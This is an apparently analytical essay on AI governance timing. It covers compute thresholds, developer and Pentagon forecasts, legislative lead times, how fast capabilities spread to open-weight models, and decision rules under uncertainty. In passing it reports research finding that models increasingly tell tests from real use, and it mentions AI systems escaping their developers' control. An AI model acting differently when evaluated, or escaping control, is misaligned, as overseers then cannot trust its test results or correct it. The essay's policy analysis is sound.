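Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the EU threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, including better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, which is much quicker than passing a new law. But the article sets no deadline and doesn't define when an amendment is necessary. In 2025, the people who drafted the Code's safety chapter asked the Commission to deal with the problem. As of 27 July 2026, the threshold was still 10^25.

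Leaving the threshold unchanged may be a defensible choice rather than neglect, since changes in algorithms and hardware push the ideal threshold in opposite directions. The drafters suggested other remedies, including a fast way for providers to contest the presumption, thresholds that account for capability, and a public statement that the Commission will enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier.

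California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the state's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but only the Legislature can change them. The engrossed version of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (the text before its final passage) provides for a yearly report with any recommended amendments, beginning by 1 January 2029.

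The growth rate of training runs gives a rough idea of how often a threshold needs review. If the largest runs grow fivefold each year, a threshold set at the frontier will be a tenth of their size after about 17 months. A yearly review is therefore frequent enough if legislators act on it within a few months. The first Illinois report is due about two and a half years after the law's enactment. Even if the largest runs grew only fourfold each year, they would be about 32 times as large by then.

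It might be best to combine a fixed review date, as in California, with an official who can change the threshold, as in the EU. The main argument against this is that the threshold determines which companies bear the cost of the law, and elected legislators have good reason to keep that decision for themselves.

A threshold tied to the largest model would move automatically. In Kumar and Manning's example, the regulator would identify the largest existing model at the start of each three-month period, and developers would have to report any model trained in that period that was at least a tenth as large. This would keep the workload stable but make it harder for developers to plan. A company might start a large training run below the threshold and finish above it, or the reverse, because of something a competitor did in the meantime. The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest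 model, and if that model was closed, it could learn this only from the developer.

California's law makes such a threshold less likely there. When the department writes its recommendations, it must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria count against thresholds based on test results, because developers get those results only once there is a model to test. Compute thresholds give developers advance notice and are simple to apply, but their advantage on verification is shrinking as companies publish less.

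### Developers who have to forecast

The EU Code also requires a forecast from the developers, who know most about their next models. Each signatory writes a safety framework that divides risks into tiers the company defines. Under Measure 1.1(2)(c), the company must then estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must justify it and explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

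If a company has two levels like OpenAI's, High and Critical, and its best model has reached High in cybersecurity, it would have to estimate when it will have a Critical model. The same framework must describe, in general terms, the safeguards the company would need at each level. If the company expects to reach Critical in a year and its engineers need two years to build the safeguards, anyone who reads both parts of the framework can see the problem while there is still time to act.

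Developers should be better placed than outsiders to make this forecast, because they know how large their next training run will be and how their unreleased models perform. But they also have reasons to distort it. Predicting an early date may impress investors, and predicting a late one may help a company avoid awkward questions from regulators. The Code gives honest companies slightly less reason to fear being wrong, because its signatories recognise that the AI Office will treat information about future developments as subject to change.

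The wording has some gaps. A company whose model has already reached its highest tier has no further tier to forecast unless it defines one. A company can also give a range so wide that it rules out almost nothing, and only the requirement to justify the range protects against this. Scoring the estimates would help. Each company will later have to recognise the event it forecast, so the AI Office could compare the forecast dates with the actual ones and learn within a few years which companies predict their own progress well.

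Companies may also base their estimates on surveys and forecasts that they produce with other providers. A pooled forecast could be more useful to a government than a set of separate ones, because a government has to be ready for the first company to reach a capability. Suppose three companies each see a 30% chance of reaching some tier within a year. If their chances were independent, the probability that at least one gets there would be

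1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%.

The chances aren't independent, since the companies use similar methods and buy similar chips. If all three would succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 30%, so the true chance is probably between 30% and the figure for independent chances. A pool would need a separate question about the first arrival, because nobody could work out that chance from the answers about each company.

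Each company defines its own tiers, so the companies would also need to agree on what they are forecasting before they could pool anything. A shared description of one capability, perhaps modelled on OpenAI's definition of Critical, would solve this while letting each company keep its own framework.

The signatories meet the AI Office in a taskforce, which discussed pooled estimates in March 2026, but it isn't clear that anything came of the discussion. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), an account of the July meeting, doesn't mention pooled estimates. Participants at that meeting discussed how to monitor models after release, how to respect copyright, and when a company may push ahead because a competitor has released something unsafe.

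Someone at the AI Office also has to use the forecasts. The experts who chaired the drafting wrote in 2025 that the office's staff were excellent but too few, and always working to urgent deadlines. It was nobody's job to follow the frontier of AI development and consider what it meant for the office's work. The experts recommended a foresight unit with strong technical experience. Without one, the office could receive a company's warning that a dangerous capability is a year away and have no one free to act on it.

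### A forecast for the Pentagon

The United States Congress has required the government itself to forecast. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the yearly defence authorisation act, required the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair the committee. It must analyse the "forecasted trajectory" of technologies that could lead to AGI, over several time horizons, and assess how adversaries might develop and use AI.

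The same committee has to write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems more advanced than any that exist today. This links a forecast to a governance proposal unusually directly, since the same officials are responsible for both and have to present them in one report. The report is due by 31 January 2027, and the unclassified part must be public. The committee's mandate ends on 31 December 2027.

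Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, found no public sign by 30 June 2026 that the Pentagon had set up the committee or that the committee had met. They add that this isn't necessarily a cause for concern, because the law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce either step. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked for a briefing on the plans within 60 days.

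Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own and requires it to meet only once every three months. Basumallik and colleagues calculate that it might meet three or four times before the report is due. They worry that its senior members will delegate the work to subordinates, who could satisfy Congress with a report that postpones the difficult disagreements. Pressure from a few interested legislators might prevent this. The eleven months between the report and the end of the mandate would leave time to carry out the policy.

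Congress also didn't define AGI in the section. Definitions differ widely, so the committee will have to choose one before its forecast can mean much. Unless it states that choice in the public report, readers won't know what kind of AI the Pentagon is preparing for.

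## Is there time to act before a capability arrives or spreads?

A forecast is of little use to a government that can't act on it in time. To turn a forecast date into a deadline, a planner subtracts the lead time, which is the time from the decision to adopt a measure until the measure works, and a margin for error:

latest safe start = arrival date − lead time − margin.

Suppose a new inspection body takes three years to set up and the government begins in January 2027, so the body starts work in January 2030. In April, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. For the body to be ready in time, even with no margin, the government would have to begin by mid-2025 on Kokotajlo's forecast and by mid-2027 on Lifland's. A January 2027 start is a year and a half too late for the first and six months early for the second.

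The median forecast date is a poor deadline, though, because a measure that is ready on that date still has a 50% chance of being late. The probability that the measure will be ready before the capability arrives is more useful. Suppose a forecast gives the capability a 30% chance of arriving before 2030 and a 40% chance of arriving before 2031. A government body that starts operating in January 2030 has a 70% chance of being in time. If the government begins a year later and the body starts operating in January 2031, that chance falls to 60%, because there is a 10% chance that the capability arrives during 2030.

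Someone who is nearly certain that a capability will arrive in 2027 sees little reason to hurry a three-year project, because it will finish too late even if hurried. That person should look for a faster measure or one that still helps after the capability has arrived.

The lead time is uncertain too. If the body is equally likely to take three years or five, its chance of being in time is the average of 70% and 52%, or 61%. This assumes the lead time and the arrival date are independent, but alarming progress in AI could make legislators move faster.

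### What happens while a law is in preparation

During a 24-month legislative process, time horizons would grow about 11-fold if they double every seven months, or 64-fold if they double every four. To finish a law before models reach a dangerous time horizon, legislators would therefore have to start when the horizon is an eleventh or a sixty-fourth as long, and the danger may look remote then. These figures assume that the trend continues, which it may not. They also don't predict effects. Successful cyberattacks, for example, wouldn't necessarily increase 64-fold if time horizons did.

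Two years is also optimistic for a large law. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act on 21 April 2021. According to a timeline by the Future of Privacy Forum (2024), the member states settled their negotiating position in December 2022 and the European Parliament settled its own in June 2023. They reached a political agreement in December 2023, and Parliament approved the final text in March 2024. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but most of its duties started later.

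The duties for high-risk systems have taken longest. The original timetable, as given by the Belgian regulator BIPT, set August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act and August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. The EU has since postponed both dates. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit checks, and from 2 August 2028 to products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. A system already on the market by then will be covered only if its design later changes significantly.

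The postponement was due to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The Commission had requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of 30 April 2025, but the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) relayed press reports that the work would run into 2026. A planner who counts only the time needed to pass a law will therefore badly underestimate the lead time. In this case, more than half of it comes after the law enters into force.

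The Commission proposed the postponement on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). European lawmakers can evidently finish in eight months when they have a hard deadline and a text to amend. But most companies welcome a postponement, so new burdens would probably take longer, although this amendment did add a few prohibitions. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which a later date doesn't change.

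| Measure | Proposed or announced | In force or open | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, entry into force | April 2021 | August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| Its rules for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| Its high-risk duties, listed uses | April 2021 | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| Its high-risk duties, regulated products | April 2021 | August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |
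| Postponement of the high-risk duties | November 2025 | July 2026 | 8 months |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | December 1953 | July 1957 | 3 years 7 months |
| UK AI Safety Institute | April 2023 | November 2023 | 6 months |

People who want an international body for AI often take the International Atomic Energy Agency as their model. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in a speech to the United Nations, and its statute took effect less than four years later. But an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has also taken a separate treaty, decades of diplomacy, continued spending and even military confrontation. These efforts worked as well as they did partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get.

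Britain set up its AI institute quickly. The government announced a taskforce on AI models in April 2023, turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, and later renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). Ministers could move fast because they needed no new law or treaty, but without a new law the institute began with no legal power to make companies hand over their models. A government can gain expertise within months, but the power to compel companies usually takes years to obtain.

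### Too late, or too early

Law generally changes more slowly than technology, a difficulty known as the pacing problem. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, records several complaints about it. Lan Xue, a dean at Tsinghua University, considers it probably the greatest challenge for effective governance. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, says technical standards are slow too. The international standard on managing AI risk took four to five years, which he thinks is far too long.

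Governments may not be able to make up for their slowness by starting earlier. The Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in the early 1980s, explains why. While a technology is new, people can still change how it develops, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and households depend on it, and it has become difficult to control.

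The AI Act illustrates both problems. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes GPT-4 as the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, almost two years after the Commission proposed the Act and nine months before the political agreement on it. If legislators had finished in eighteen months, they would have done so before any model crossed the threshold the Act now uses for its strictest duties on general-purpose models. *The closing window for AI governance*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, criticises rules that take years when the technology changes in months, but also warns that the AI Act may be premature and commit institutions to the wrong path.

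Ojanen and colleagues review several remedies that legal scholars have proposed. One is anticipatory governance, which means giving governments the staff and methods to study possible futures while they can still intervene. This addresses the lack of knowledge only if someone with authority uses the results, and Ojanen and colleagues note that governments still apply foresight piecemeal.

Technology-neutral laws regulate uses and effects without naming a particular technique, so they go out of date more slowly. But they can move the delay from the legislature to the committee of engineers that writes the technical standards. The EU's high-risk rules, for example, impose a general duty to manage risk but leave the details of what to build to standards, which arrived late.

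Regulatory sandboxes let officials learn from supervised trials before they write detailed rules. They work best for products that companies want approved, and people planning cyberattacks, for example, would not apply. A sunset clause makes a law expire unless legislators renew it, which limits the damage from a rule written too early, but a useful rule could also lapse because of an unrelated political quarrel.

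An if-then rule is another partial answer. Legislators can pass it while control is still possible and let later tests supply the knowledge, but they still have to choose which capabilities to cover. None of these remedies does much without people to apply it, consistent with the European experts' emphasis on resources for enforcement.

The pacing problem is also easy to exaggerate. A law against breaking into computers applies to an attacker who uses a new AI model on the day it comes out. The rules that lag are mainly those that depend on how the technology works, such as a list of required tests.

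### From the first model to everybody's model

For many harms, the deadline for acting is later than the one we have used so far, the day a capability first exists. The first model with a dangerous capability usually belongs to a large company that controls who may use it, so criminals typically have to wait for a similar model that they can download or afford to train.

Pilz and colleagues explain why they don't wait long. Chips deliver more computation per dollar each year, and better algorithms need less computation for the same result. They cite estimates that the price performance of AI chips doubles about every two years and that, in image recognition, the computation needed for a fixed result halves every nine months. Together these give

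cost after t months = original cost × 2^(−t/24) × 2^(−t/9).

Training cost falls to about 1/13 of its starting level in two years and 1/161 in four. At that rate, an image classifier that cost $1,000 to train in 2017 would have cost about $6 in 2021, and it actually cost $5. Language models may follow a different rate, but the one example Pilz and colleagues give shows a similar drop. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

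The same progress also lets leading companies train a better model on the same budget, so they tend to discover each new capability first and stay ahead as older ones spread. This leaves what Pilz and colleagues call a critical period between when a leading company discovers a dangerous capability and when reckless or malicious actors obtain it.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this period an adaptation buffer and bases a strategy on it. She is replying to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into models. Toner accepts that the threat is real but doubts that such controls can last. If a capability costs $100 million today and the formula above holds, it will cost $1 million in just over three and a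 half years. Governments would then have to watch everyone with a million dollars, and soon afterwards nearly everyone. She compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to worry about the traces in ordinary soil.

Her alternative is to use the buffer to prepare society. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to find such preparations by tracing a capability from development and spread to harmful use, the initial harm and its wider impact. Adaptation changes the later steps without changing the AI or limiting its spread. For example, if criminals use AI to write personalised phishing emails, a company can hide its employees' contact details to make attacks harder to attempt. It can also train staff and let very few of them open sensitive files, so that fewer attempts succeed, and keep false documents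 on its servers, so that a thief gains less from a successful attack. These defences don't restrict legitimate users of AI, whereas a model that refuses all questions about viruses is also less useful to medical students.

### How long is the buffer?

The best current evidence on how quickly capabilities spread comes from comparing closed models with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. An Epoch AI analysis from May found that open-weight models have trailed the strongest closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, on an index that combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months. The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of furniture assembly from photographs.

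Cyber skills matter more here, and Britain's AISI measured them directly. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On the main simulated network, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. In 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

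The evidence from the simulated networks is weaker, because AISI has few of them and they contain no active defenders. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. Attackers have no financial reason to wait. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and little more than a dollar with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model.

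The lag between closed and open-weight models won't necessarily keep shrinking. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had seen, and AISI does not claim that open-weight models will match them on the same schedule. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test with the American government's AI testing centre, found that Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model from July, was still well below the newest closed models. Planners have to forecast the lag as well as the arrival date, because they can't know how long a capability will stay exclusive to closed models until an open-weight model catches up.

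Defenders may also have less time than the lag suggests. They start preparing when they learn of the capability, and Pilz and colleagues warn that developers may overlook some dangerous abilities until many people are using the model. Early notice from developers, like OpenAI's warning about Astra, gives defenders more time.

### Which defences can wait?

If a defence takes L months to build and the capability spreads B months after it first appears, work has to start L − B months before the first appearance. If B is four to seven months, work on a defence that takes 18 months has to start 11 to 14 months before the capability appears, while work on one that takes three months can start when it appears.

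Toner suggests two ways to lengthen this period. Developers can make it end later by delaying the release of open-weight equivalents, or forecasters and testers can make it start earlier by recognising sooner that a specific capability is coming. Six extra months of warning help a defender as much as a six-month delay in the spread, provided that people trust the warning enough to spend money in response.

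Neither Toner nor Bernardi and colleagues estimate how long their proposed defences would take, so the following division is a rough judgement.

| Defence | Can it start once the capability appears? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Using the new model to find and repair software flaws | Often | Defenders can get access before attackers do |
| Staff training and tighter access to sensitive files | Yes | Each organisation can order these itself |
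| Plans for recovery after a large cyberattack | Partly | Plans take months, spare equipment takes longer |
| Replacing outdated systems in hospitals and power grids | No | Budgets, purchasing and installation take years |
| Mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA | No, unless the law is already in place | Legislators have to act first |
| Stocks of protective equipment and capacity to make vaccines quickly | No | Factories and supply chains come first |
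| International agreements on prosecuting attackers | No | Several governments have to agree |

Most defences against biological attack take a long time to set up, so a government needs a forecast, or at least a decision to prepare without one. It can shorten the lead times by doing the slow parts early. If a law on DNA screening already exists, for instance, an official may need only weeks to extend it to more companies.

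Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving such help. The laboratory trial later found that the 2025 models helped novices little, so she may have set the starting point too early. If so, the mistake would have done little harm, because stockpiles and disease monitoring also help against natural epidemics.

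For some dangers there may be no buffer. If AI systems escape their developers' control, the harm can begin with the first model, and Toner says her argument doesn't cover that case. If someone steals the weights of a leading model, the buffer ends at once. Someone may also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Pilz and colleagues note that specialised biological models may need so little computation that a small laboratory could be the first to build a dangerous one. Toner also doubts that adaptation would be enough if AI advanced so fast that several new threats arrived within a few years.

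A buffer is also of limited use against capabilities that make attack much easier than defence. Even an excellent model of proteins, for example, may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model helped design. Pilz and colleagues therefore want governments to have ways of restricting the spread of such capabilities ready in advance. One way would be to ban publishing the weights of certain models. If that ban took 39 months from proposal to entry into force, as the AI Act did, and the buffer were four to seven months, lawmakers would have to propose it 32 to 35 months before the capability first appeared anywhere.

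## What can be decided while forecasters disagree?

Some measures have to start years before the capability they address arrives, so governments must decide on them while forecasters still disagree. Governments could give each outcome a probability and compare the measures' expected benefits and drawbacks. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think governments shouldn't do this for the worst outcomes, because nobody can justify the probabilities.

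### Are the probabilities good enough?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, consider what could support a claim such as "AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction". An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but no past cases resemble extinction by AI. A good model can sometimes replace past cases, as when astronomers extrapolate from many small asteroid impacts to rare large ones. But nobody has a comparable model of how a new technology and the people governing it will behave.

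Forecasters are left to rely on their own judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In a months-long tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The middle half of the experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%.

Forecasters might still earn trust through a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such a record shows almost nothing about rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event, and another who also knows it but never gives an answer below 1%. The two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. The second forecaster's habit matters on only one question in a hundred, and it costs little even there. If ε is the lowest answer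 the second forecaster will give, the gap between their average scores is on the order of ε² under the logarithmic rule, a standard way of scoring forecasts. Luck also moves the averages, and its effect shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions. Showing that the second forecaster is worse therefore takes on the order of

1/ε⁴ = 1/0.01⁴ = 100 million questions.

This number applies only if the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, their scores differ only on the rare events and most of the luck cancels out. A rough calculation then gives about 100,000 questions, of which about 1,000 have a true probability below 1%. That is still a lot, but a large forecasting platform might manage it. The results would be less useful for deciding whom to trust on AI, because someone who is good at predicting rare floods or coups may have no special insight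 into extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, on political grounds, that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. If a government bans the publication of powerful models, it should justify the ban to the people who would have used them, and a forecaster's guess is a poor justification.

They do think forecasts of milestones, such as benchmark scores or economic effects, can guide lower-stakes policies, because such events happen often enough for people to learn who predicts them well. For extreme risks, they want policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible.

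The argument is strongest for extinction and weaker for smaller harms such as cybercrime, where forecasters have past cases to learn from. Uncertainty also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader commenting on the essay makes this point and adds that policies should also do more good than harm if the risk is high. Requiring a policy to help when the risk is negligible tests it in only one possible future.

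### Resilience, and where it divides people

Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is resilience, a society's capacity to absorb shocks and limit damage. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. They recommend measures such as technical expertise in government, early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, and help for software developers who use AI to find flaws before attackers do. They call these "no regret" policies, meaning that they help however AI develops.

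The essay also recommends some measures that don't fit that description. Open models and competition between developers would spread power and give more defenders access to good tools, but the essay concedes that they could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Restricting powerful AI to a few developers might help contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate power and leave many products dependent on the same model, so one flaw could affect all of them.

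Compromise is difficult here because a measure that reduces the danger in one future increases it in the other. The AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes six of the essay's premises, including the idea that society can set aside "speculative" risks and needn't prepare for dangers that aren't immediate enough.

In another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, published in May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor describe when a government's intervention becomes "extraordinary". It may restrict people before there is evidence of harm, burden people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypass the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger its justification must be. They consider voluntary testing before a model's release fairly mild by this standard and accept that it could give defenders time to prepare. They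 object mainly to permanent control over which models anyone may publish.

### The costs of acting early and late

Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", because AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Waiting may not even bring good data. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

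Casper and co-authors' *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues against demanding too much evidence before governments act. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to be on the other side, but a reporting duty can satisfy both, because some evidence exists only if someone is required to collect it. *AI as Normal Technology*, for instance, says that researchers know strikingly little about how criminals use AI, and it recommends "evidence-seeking" policies to fill such gaps. A reporting duty is easy to justify to sceptics because the evidence may support their view.

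According to Sarma and colleagues, preparing too little could lead to dangerous capabilities being released without safeguards, regulatory chaos, and lost ground to countries with a more coherent strategy. Even if AI takes until 2050 to transform society, a government that began preparing in the 2020s would seem to have lost little, since it would still have its trained staff and testing centres.

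But preparing too much also does harm, which is harder to see. Compliance is easier for large companies than for start-ups, and strict rules can hinder defensive uses of AI. Nobody can count the inventions that researchers never attempted. Sarma and colleagues warn that if officials ignore these harms, the danger of a catastrophe can justify almost any amount of precaution.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock propose keeping most of these costs low by having governments build the ability to regulate without yet regulating heavily. Governments would gather information from developers, protect whistleblowers, learn to test models, and write legal definitions that officials can update quickly. Taxpayers would bear nearly all of the cost, with little effect on companies.

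This is an attractive plan, but Winter and Bullock overstate the argument for it. They reason that if AI might transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, almost any government action that improves the outcome even slightly is worthwhile. That is very close to the reasoning Sarma and colleagues warn against. Few people in government understand AI well, and marginal projects take their time away from better ones.

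### What two opposing camps agree on

The case for policies that suit many futures would be stronger if people who expect different futures supported the same policies, and some evidence suggests they do. In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology hosted a workshop where several researchers from both camps spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future. They were surprised to find none. The *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams then wrote a joint statement for the magazine Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

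They still disagreed greatly about the longer term. The *AI 2027* side gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for "strong AGI", which they defined roughly as AI that can match or beat the best people at virtually everything, while being faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to remain better than AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

Despite this, both sides agreed on a fairly long list of policies. They wanted governments to require the leading developers to disclose their safety measures, have independent auditors examine models during and after training, protect whistleblowers, and employ people who can follow what the industry is doing. They opposed giving today's AI autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. They also thought it would be dangerous for a company to make very rapid progress in secret, so they wanted the public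 to learn quickly about new capabilities and safety incidents.

The statement's factual predictions have held up less well than its policies. All its signatories thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that the world in early 2029 would look much as it did in 2025. A year later, the AI Futures Project forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so its members probably wouldn't sign those predictions again. The agreed policies don't depend on the date, though an earlier date makes them more urgent.

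The agreement also leaves out the hardest choices. The statement takes no position on pausing development or publishing the weights of powerful models, and the two camps would want a government to do opposite things on both. The measures they agree on are mostly cheap and easy to reverse.

### Comparing measures without picking a forecast

Planners in other fields have developed methods for making decisions when they can't agree on probabilities. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the field of "decision-making under deep uncertainty" developed in the 2000s and has influenced American defence planning, financial supervision and flood protection in the Netherlands. In one of its methods, robust decision-making, planners test each measure against many possible futures. They look for measures that do well in most of them and for cheap protection against the worst. They also agree in advance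 on signposts, which are observations that would make them reopen the choice.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works and why it doesn't remove every disagreement. The values are each measure's net benefit in billions of dollars.

| Measure | Slow progress | Steady progress | Fast progress | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and incident reports | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 19 |
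| Defences against cyber and biological attacks | 1 | 5 | 12 | 6 | 1 | 12 |
| Strict licences for training the largest models | −10 | 7 | 24 | 7 | −10 | 13 |

A measure's regret in a given future is how much less it is worth than the best measure for that future. If progress is fast, for example, licences are worth 24 and testing only 5, so a government that chose testing has a regret of 19.

The best choice depends on the decision rule. Licences have the highest average benefit, testing has the best worst case, and defences have the smallest maximum regret. An official who cares most about avoiding a serious mistake would choose differently from one who wants the most benefit on average, even if they agreed on every number in the table.

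The average treats the three futures as equally likely. Suppose instead that fast progress has probability f, and that slow and steady progress share the rest equally. The expected values are then

- testing: 3.5 + 1.5f
- defences: 3 + 9f
- licences: −1.5 + 25.5f.

Testing is best if f is below about 7%, defences are best from there to about 27%, and licences are best above that. As with the biosecurity safeguards, forecasters can disagree and still recommend the same measure. For example, forecasters who put f at 10% and 25% would both recommend defences. This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to unreliable probabilities. But if respected forecasters range from 1% to 60%, each of the three measures is best on some forecast, and the calculation can't determine which to choose.

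A known weakness of the regret rule is that whoever draws up the list of options can change the result by adding one that nobody would choose. Suppose an adviser adds a worldwide pause, worth −40, −5 and 40 in the three futures. None of the rules selects the pause, but it raises the best value under fast progress from 24 to 40. The largest regret then rises to 28 for defences but only to 16 for licences, so the rule now selects licences.

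Planners can often do better by redesigning a measure than by arguing over the decision rule. A government could pass the licensing law now but have it take effect only when officials see agreed signs of fast progress. If this delayed law is worth −1, 5 and 19 in the three futures, its average is 7.7 and its largest regret is 5, both better than for any of the three original measures. But if officials recognise fast progress so late that the delayed law's value in that future falls below 17, immediate licences have the higher average again.

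### Which policies can wait, and for what?

Sarma and colleagues apply similar reasoning without numbers. The investments they consider robust are expertise, the ability to test models, the tracking of capability trends and forums for international coordination. Other policies make sense only on a particular timeline. Strict near-term safety requirements are based on the assumption that powerful AI is close, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs is based on the assumption that it isn't. Sarma and colleagues want governments to state these assumptions and revisit them as evidence arrives.

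They also match each kind of policy to the evidence that should prompt it. Safety rules should depend on demonstrated capabilities, as if-then commitments do. Governments should support research and train specialists continuously, since stopping and restarting with each new forecast would waste money. They can base labour policy on observed effects such as job losses and falling wages.

That last recommendation depends on governments building the system before job losses occur, even if they wait until then to pay out the money. Retraining places, unemployment insurance funding, and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs all take years of legislative and administrative work to set up. Sarma and colleagues add that retraining might not help much if AI automated a wide range of office work at once, because there might be no comparable jobs to retrain for.

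Their advice on signposts is less clear. They ask for concrete triggers, including the automation of more than half of AI research, but they also warn against letting such indicators set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests that were expected to remain difficult for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. The two pieces of advice are compatible if a trigger only requires officials to hold a review. But officials can decide to do nothing after a review, so this offers less protection than an automatic response.

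### Five versions of Britain in 2030

The British government has given its departments a common set of futures to test their policies against. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates a set from 2023 and keeps its method. For the 2023 set, more than 70 experts helped choose five factors that were both important and very uncertain, such as how capable AI would become and how well countries would cooperate. Each factor had two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. The office removed those that made little sense, and experts voted to select five of the remaining 13. The new edition treats job losses as a sixth factor and updates the evidence.

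| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Beats people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Few people adopt it, and security measures contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | The same | Many people lose jobs, and security measures struggle |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Workers adapt, and the economy booms |
| Transformation Economy | The same | Job losses are widespread, and most profits go overseas |
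| Take-Off | Beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI systems with the wrong aims pose severe risks |

The office doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is. It leaves out any new action by the British government so that departments can add their own policies. A department can then ask what a planned rule would achieve in each scenario and what it would have to change.

The most useful comparisons are between scenarios in which AI is about equally capable, such as Slow Burn and Open Frontier. Security measures work in Slow Burn but are much harder to make effective in Open Frontier. A department that prepared only for fast progress would miss that problem. Stronger cyber defences seem worthwhile in at least Open Frontier and Take-Off, which are at opposite ends of the capability range.

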